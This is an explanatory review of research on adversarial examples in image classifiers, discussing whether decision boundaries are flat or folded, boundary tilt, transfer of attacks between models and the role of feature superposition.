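The cat and the two dogs show how a boundary can be flatter near every image and still more complex overall. The best straight line passes 0.2 from each animal, while a V made of two straight pieces, each halfway between the cat and one dog, passes 0.54 from each. The pieces meet at (0, −1.05), which is 1.45 from each animal, so an attack that goes just far enough to cross the boundary crosses it where it is straight. If a standard network had learned the horizontal line with small ripples in it, adversarial training could remove the ripples and add the fold. The boundary would then be flatter when measured close to the animals but more complex when measured by the number of large folds.

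The thresholded classifier is similar. An attack that follows its gradient keeps every active coordinate at a magnitude of at least 0.18, above the threshold of 0.12, and doesn't change the inactive ones, so the classifier is exactly linear along the whole attack. But the normal of the boundary that the attack reaches involves only the coordinates that are active in that input. Another input usually has a different set of active coordinates, and its attack reaches a piece of the boundary almost perpendicular to the first.

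The distances in the published studies fit this account. The evidence for flattening comes from the immediate surroundings of images and from the paths of attacks, and so do ExactLine's lower region counts for robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks. Kienitz and colleagues infer folds between a training image and neighbours at least 2.75 away. None of these studies measured both scales in the same networks, so the account is plausible but untested.

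### What a difference in hyperplane scores can mean

If adversarial training removes small ripples and adds or keeps large bends, the ranking of two networks in a hyperplane fit will depend on how widely the boundary points are spread. Consider two invented boundaries that both rise with a slope of 0.5. The first has ripples with a standard deviation of 0.02 but no larger bend. The second is smooth and has a curvature of 0.05, like a sphere of radius 20. With many points spread evenly along one coordinate, the scores would be:

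| Range of the sample | R², rippled boundary | R², smoothly bent boundary |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.981 | 0.9998 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.9998 | 0.984 |

The bent boundary scores higher than the rippled one over the narrow range and lower over the wide one. Since adversarial training moves the boundary outwards, a test that uses whatever points its attacks find may sample the rippled boundary over the narrow range and the bent one over the wide range. The scores would then be 0.981 and 0.984, and the two boundaries would look equally flat.

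A lower score for the adversarially trained network is therefore not yet evidence that its boundary is more complex. If the gap persists when both samples have the same spread, fitting hyperplanes to boundary points around single images can help find the cause. If these local fits are good but the shared fit is poor, that would suggest the boundary bends between images. If both are poor, that would mean the boundary bends even within the distance an attack can move a single image.

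A high score can also mislead. In the noise-free example with 3,072 coordinates, an attack that follows the thresholded classifier's gradient changes only the active coordinates and stops when they add up to zero. The inactive coordinates are still zero, so all 3,072 also add up to zero. Every boundary point the attack finds therefore lies on the hyperplane that forms the linear classifier's boundary. With enough points, both classifiers would get a perfect predicted R², even though the thresholded classifier is about 12 times as robust and its boundary is made of a huge number of differently oriented pieces.

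Comparing the fitted normal with the gradient of the logit gap would distinguish the two classifiers. For the linear classifier, the normal and the gradient are parallel. For the thresholded one, the fitted normal has equal weights on all 3,072 coordinates, while the gradient at any of these boundary points is nonzero on only 18 of them, so the cosine between them is √(18/3,072), or about 0.08.

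## Whether flat boundaries explain vulnerability

A flat boundary makes a network easy to fool only if it runs close to the images. So even if the pairwise boundaries of standard networks are nearly flat, we still need to explain why they are so close to the images. One possible reason is that gradient descent favours simple boundaries over folded ones that would be farther from the images. But some flat boundaries are far from the data, and a classifier can go from robust to fragile without its boundary bending.

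### Why training may end in a flat boundary

Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers*, studied two-layer networks trained on data that a hyperplane can separate. The networks use leaky rectified linear units, which pass positive signals through unchanged and multiply negative ones by a constant α between 0 and 1. Half of the units add to the output and half subtract from it:

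N(x) = v Σ σ(wᵢ·x) − v Σ σ(uᵢ·x),

where σ is the response of a unit and the sign of N(x) is the predicted class. Such a network can fit separable data with a very crooked boundary. In a two-dimensional example with 100 units, the boundary was crooked when the random starting weights were large (a standard deviation of 30) and almost straight when they were small (0.001). With small starting weights, the wᵢ had gathered into one tight bundle and the uᵢ into another.

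Bundles straighten the boundary. If all the wᵢ equal w and all the uᵢ equal u, then N(x) is proportional to σ(w·x) − σ(u·x). Because σ always increases, N(x) is zero exactly on the hyperplane w·x = u·x. (This argument fails for an ordinary rectified linear unit where w·x and u·x are both negative, because the unit is constant for negative inputs.) N is still non-linear, because its gradient is proportional to w − u where both products are positive but to w − αu where only w·x is positive.

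Sarussi and colleagues prove that, for bundles of radius r with averages w̄ and ū, the network agrees with the linear classifier wherever |(w̄ − ū)·x| is at least 2r‖x‖. Each boundary point x therefore lies within 2r‖x‖/‖w̄ − ū‖ of the hyperplane. If r is a hundredth of ‖w̄ − ū‖ and an image has length 30, this bound is 0.6.

They also prove that bundles form if, from some stage of training onwards, all the wᵢ agree on the sign they give each training point, and so do all the uᵢ. They observed this agreement on several datasets but did not prove that training always reaches it. The result is only about flatness, though in one special case the learned weights maximise a kind of margin, which tends to keep the hyperplane away from the training points.

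### Averaged features

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) links simple boundaries to vulnerability. The data form k clusters in d dimensions, each belonging to one of two classes, with noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The cluster centres are perpendicular to one another and have length √d. Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent from small starting weights gives all the positive units of a two-layer network nearly the same weights, proportional to the sum of the positive centres, and does the same for the negative units with the negative centres. The boundary near the data is then a single hyperplane.

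The synthetic experiment uses d = 3,072 and k = 10, with five clusters in each class. For an input at a positive centre, the positive sum gives d and the negative sum gives 0. The hyperplane's normal, the difference between the two sums, has length √(kd) ≈ 175, so the input is 3,072/175 ≈ 17.5 from the boundary. Any two centres are √(2d) ≈ 78.4 apart, so a folded boundary halfway between opposing clusters would be 39.2 from each centre. The flat boundary is less than half as far from the centres as the folded one, although both classify clean data almost perfectly.

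In general, the folded boundary is √(k/2) times as far away as the flat one. With one cluster per class, k = 2 and this factor is 1, so the flat boundary is as robust as any other. Using one hyperplane reduces robustness when the classes have many separate parts.

The proof requires the dimension d to be at least of order k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. If the unspecified constant is 1, 3,072 dimensions would allow only two clusters. The evidence for ten clusters therefore comes from the experiment, where the network did learn averaged features.

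Li and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears if the network learns to predict clusters instead of classes. To test this on images, they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet-18 on the two group labels and another on the ten original labels. When both had to choose between the two groups, the network trained on ten labels withstood attacks better. The same happened with odd and even MNIST digits. But standard CIFAR-10 networks already learn from ten labels and still have a robust accuracy of 0%. They may average over different kinds of cat, for example, but the experiments don't test that or measure whether the boundary is flat in pixel space.

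### Similar boundaries and transfer

Flat boundaries would also help explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If two models separate the same classes with nearly the same hyperplane, a perturbation that crosses one boundary by a small distance will usually cross the other. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how close the boundaries of different models are. They followed lines from test images towards the nearest image of another class, towards an adversarial example, and towards a random input of another class. On each line they recorded where each model's prediction first changed.

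One study compared the decision boundaries of three models trained on MNIST, namely logistic regression, a support vector machine (another linear classifier) and a fully connected network. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were closer to each other than to the image. In the direction of the nearest image of another class, the logistic regression boundary was about 4 from the original image on average, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from the logistic regression boundary. Since logistic regression has exactly flat pairwise boundaries, the network's boundary was close to a flat one along these lines. This is indirect evidence of flatness, though from a dataset on which linear classifiers already do well. Closeness alone would not be evidence of flatness, because two spherical boundaries with nearly the same centre and radius would also be close, and attacks would transfer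 between them.

Tramèr and colleagues then compared a standard network with an adversarially trained one. In the adversarial direction, the standard network's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average. The gap between the two networks' boundaries was 0.63, compared with 0.32 between two standard networks. Perturbations of length 5 were therefore long enough to cross both boundaries. The early form of adversarial training they used had hardly moved the boundary, whereas later versions move it further.

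They also counted how many perpendicular directions lead to an adversarial example within a length of 5. For one fully connected network the average was 44, and 25 of these also fooled a second network. For two convolutional networks the averages were only 15 and 2. A single hyperplane can account for many such directions. If it is at distance m and the attack may have length ε, up to (ε/m)² perpendicular directions can reach it, or 25 for m = 1 and ε = 5.

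Another of their experiments comes close to testing whether one w works for a whole class pair. They took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and moved every digit a distance of 4 along it, towards the other class.

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
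| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The fully connected network was almost as easy to fool with this shared direction as the linear model. The convolutional network, which is more like modern image classifiers, was much harder to fool.

Transfer also depends on the data. Tramèr and colleagues altered two central pixels so that they had opposite signs in every image of a 3 and the same sign in every image of a 7. A linear model can't use this pattern, but a quadratic model can, because the sign of the two pixels' product identifies the class. Both models were still easy to fool, but ​different changes fooled each one, and the attacks no longer transferred between them. On the unaltered digits, more than 60% of the attacks had transferred.

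### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that linear behaviour isn't enough to cause adversarial examples. Their counterexample is a linear support vector machine that has 10,000 inputs but no adversarial examples. It was trained on two classes of 100 × 100 images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. It learned to ignore the left half and weight all pixels on the right equally. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, changing 5,000 pixels by 0.5 each. Each change is about 16 times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and the resulting image also looks halfway between the classes to a person.

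Tanay and Griffin also dispute the role of dimension in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument. The shift w·η grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score w·x that it has to overcome. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, fooling a linear classifier on 99% of them still took a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel. A change aligned with w gains a larger advantage over random noise as the number of inputs grows, but it doesn't become any less visible.

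What matters, they argue, is how the boundary is tilted relative to the data. Let b be a direction of length 1 that points from the average of one class to the average of the other. Let z be a perpendicular direction in which the images don't vary at all. Consider boundaries that pass through the point midway between the two averages, with normal

c = cos θ·b + sin θ·z.

An image at position 1 along b, measured from that midpoint, has the score c·b = cos θ. The score is positive for every tilt θ below 90°, so all these boundaries classify the image correctly. Since c has length 1, cos θ is also the image's distance from the boundary. The shortest attack subtracts (cos θ)c from the image, which leaves it at position 1 − cos²θ along b.

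| Tilt θ | Distance to the boundary | Position along b after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 85° | 0.087 | 0.992 |
| 89° | 0.017 | 0.9997 |

At a tilt of 85°, the attack is less than a tenth as long as it is without tilt. Nearly all of the change is along z, so the image stays almost where it was between the two classes. The tilted and untilted boundaries are both flat, so a hyperplane would fit either one without error. To detect the tilt, we would have to compare the fitted normal with the difference between the class averages.

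The tilt doesn't reduce accuracy here because the images don't vary along z. If they did, the boundary tilted by 85° would misclassify an image at position 1 when its coordinate along z was below −0.087. This would almost never happen with a standard deviation of 0.02 along z, but with 0.1 it would happen to about 19% of such images if the variation were normally distributed. Strong tilts therefore preserve accuracy only along directions of low variance, and natural images have many such directions.

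Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines to separate 3s from 7s and found that the boundary's tilt rose from about 4° with strong regularisation to about 83° with weak regularisation. At the larger tilt, an average digit would be an eighth as far from a centred boundary as at the smaller one. Test error was lowest between these extremes. They conclude that strong tilt is a symptom of overfitting, which proper regularisation can prevent.

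This diagnosis is less convincing for deep networks, which are easy to fool even when they do well on test images. But good test accuracy doesn't rule out tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary. One possible source of this tilt is the random starting weights that remain after training in Melamed and colleagues' theorem, which can tilt the boundary's normal toward directions in which the training data don't vary.

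However, tilt can't explain every vulnerable flat boundary. When both classes in Li and colleagues' model have the same number of clusters, the boundary's normal points exactly along the difference between the class averages, so the tilt is zero. The boundary is still √(k/2) times closer to the cluster centres than necessary. Tanay and Griffin allow for such cases, since they expect some adversarial examples even when the boundary lies midway between two class averages.

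### Angles at the crossing

If the boundary is tilted by 85°, the line between the two class averages should cross it at only 5° to its surface, while the shortest attack should cross at 90°. The measurements in *Persistent Classification* follow this pattern. Lines between test images and lines to adversarial examples both crossed the boundary obliquely, but the lines to adversarial examples crossed closer to a right angle. The paper suggests that oblique boundaries may be related to vulnerability.

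The angles are weak evidence for tilt unless they are compared with those expected by chance. In 3,072 dimensions, a random line typically meets a random hyperplane at about 1° to its surface, so a line that crosses at 10° is much better aligned with the hyperplane's normal than a random one. Curved boundaries can also produce oblique crossings.

Another result in *Persistent Classification* suggests that the boundary isn't flat on the scale of random noise. The paper defines an image's persistence as roughly the highest noise level at which at least 70% of noisy copies keep their class. Along a line from a goldfinch photograph to an adversarial example, persistence fell sharply as the line crossed the decision boundary of VGG16, an ImageNet network. If the boundary were flat, points equally far from it on either side would have the same persistence. The drop suggests that the boundary bends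 around the adversarial side, so the adversarial class occupies only a narrow region there.

### Class regions that fill the input space

Salvatore and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which networks are easy to fool because each class takes up too much of the input space. For each class, they consider all inputs to which the network gives a probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they start from an image of random pixels and follow the gradient that raises the class's log-probability, keeping pixel values in range, until the probability passes 0.9. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary, using the participation ratio

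d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the samples' principal components. If the samples vary equally in n directions and not at all in the rest, d is n.

Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class have a participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension, of about 10. Samples of a class from a standard WideResNet have a ratio of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, and those from the most robust networks have a ratio of about 250. As robust accuracy rose across 18 networks, the dimension fell and the sampled sets were further from random starting images. In one of the most robust networks, samples of horses, dogs and deer, with dimensions between 80 and 140, were recognizable, while samples from high-dimensional sets looked like noise.

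A toy model connects dimension and distance. Suppose the set is an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D dimensions of input space, with its centre at a random point of the cube. Each coordinate of another random point differs from the centre's by a squared amount of 1/6 on average. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, this difference counts in full. In the other d directions the total difference is about √(d/6), and the ellipsoid covers some of it. If R is the root mean square of its radii, the average squared distance is approximately

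(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

If R is large enough for the second term to vanish, the distance is about 21.7 for d = 250 and 1.4 for d = 3,060. But the set's size matters as much as its dimension. A ball of radius 1 in 3,060 dimensions would be 21.6 away, about as far as the ellipsoid with 250 dimensions.

This account is compatible with flat boundaries. For an exactly linear classifier with two classes, the sampling procedure moves every random image along the same vector w until the probability reaches 0.9. If no pixel reaches the limit of its range, the samples vary in every direction except w, so their dimension is about 3,071. A value of 3,060 is therefore close to what the linearity hypothesis predicts. A high dimension also does not make a classifier vulnerable by itself. Tanay and Griffin's classifier has no adversarial examples, although samples for its black-and-white classes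 would vary in nearly all 10,000 directions.

The value of 250 for robust networks is harder to explain with a few flat boundaries. Nine hyperplanes, one for each rival class, would restrict the samples in at most nine directions, so the class regions of these networks probably have a more complicated shape, at least far from photographs. But part of the difference may come from the threshold. Standard networks often give correctly classified photographs a probability of 95% or more, whereas robust networks give them 60% to 70%, so a threshold of 0.9 selects unusually extreme inputs only for robust networks.

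Salvatore and colleagues also object that the linear account does not easily explain why attacks with many steps work better than one-step attacks. If the logit gap were exactly linear, the first gradient would already give the best direction, and further steps would not help. The large difference that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found between the two kinds of attack on a standard ResNet-18 is therefore strong evidence that the logit gap is not linear over the whole length of the attack, but it is not evidence against a flat boundary, which a non-linear function can also have.

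### Features that share directions

Superposition may be one reason why a boundary's normal points in a direction that helps attackers. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. An attacker can change many unrelated features a little so that their side effects add up. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension in small artificial networks, but was cautious about extending this to real networks.

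Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a case in which the boundaries are exactly flat. Each input contains evidence for n classes, and the correct class is the one with the most. A linear network compresses the input to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and computes the logits from these. Let wᵢ be the vector that reads out class i. Changing the evidence for an unrelated class i shifts the gap between the logits of classes j and k in proportion to wᵢ·(wₖ − wⱼ). The shift would be zero if the vectors were perpendicular.

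Attacks found by projected gradient descent closely matched the best perturbation computed from these vectors, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is largely expected from the algebra of a linear network. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' features became more similarly arranged, which is more informative. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted structure in attacks on vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. They regard superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

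Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested cause and effect in both directions, using toy networks that store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Increasing superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They couldn't control superposition in ResNet-18 on ImageNet, so there they tested only the effect of adversarial training. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's activations from a few features at a time, and found that these worked better on more robust networks. They take this as a sign that more robust networks have less superposition. Even if they are right, reducing superposition directly might not make a real network more robust.
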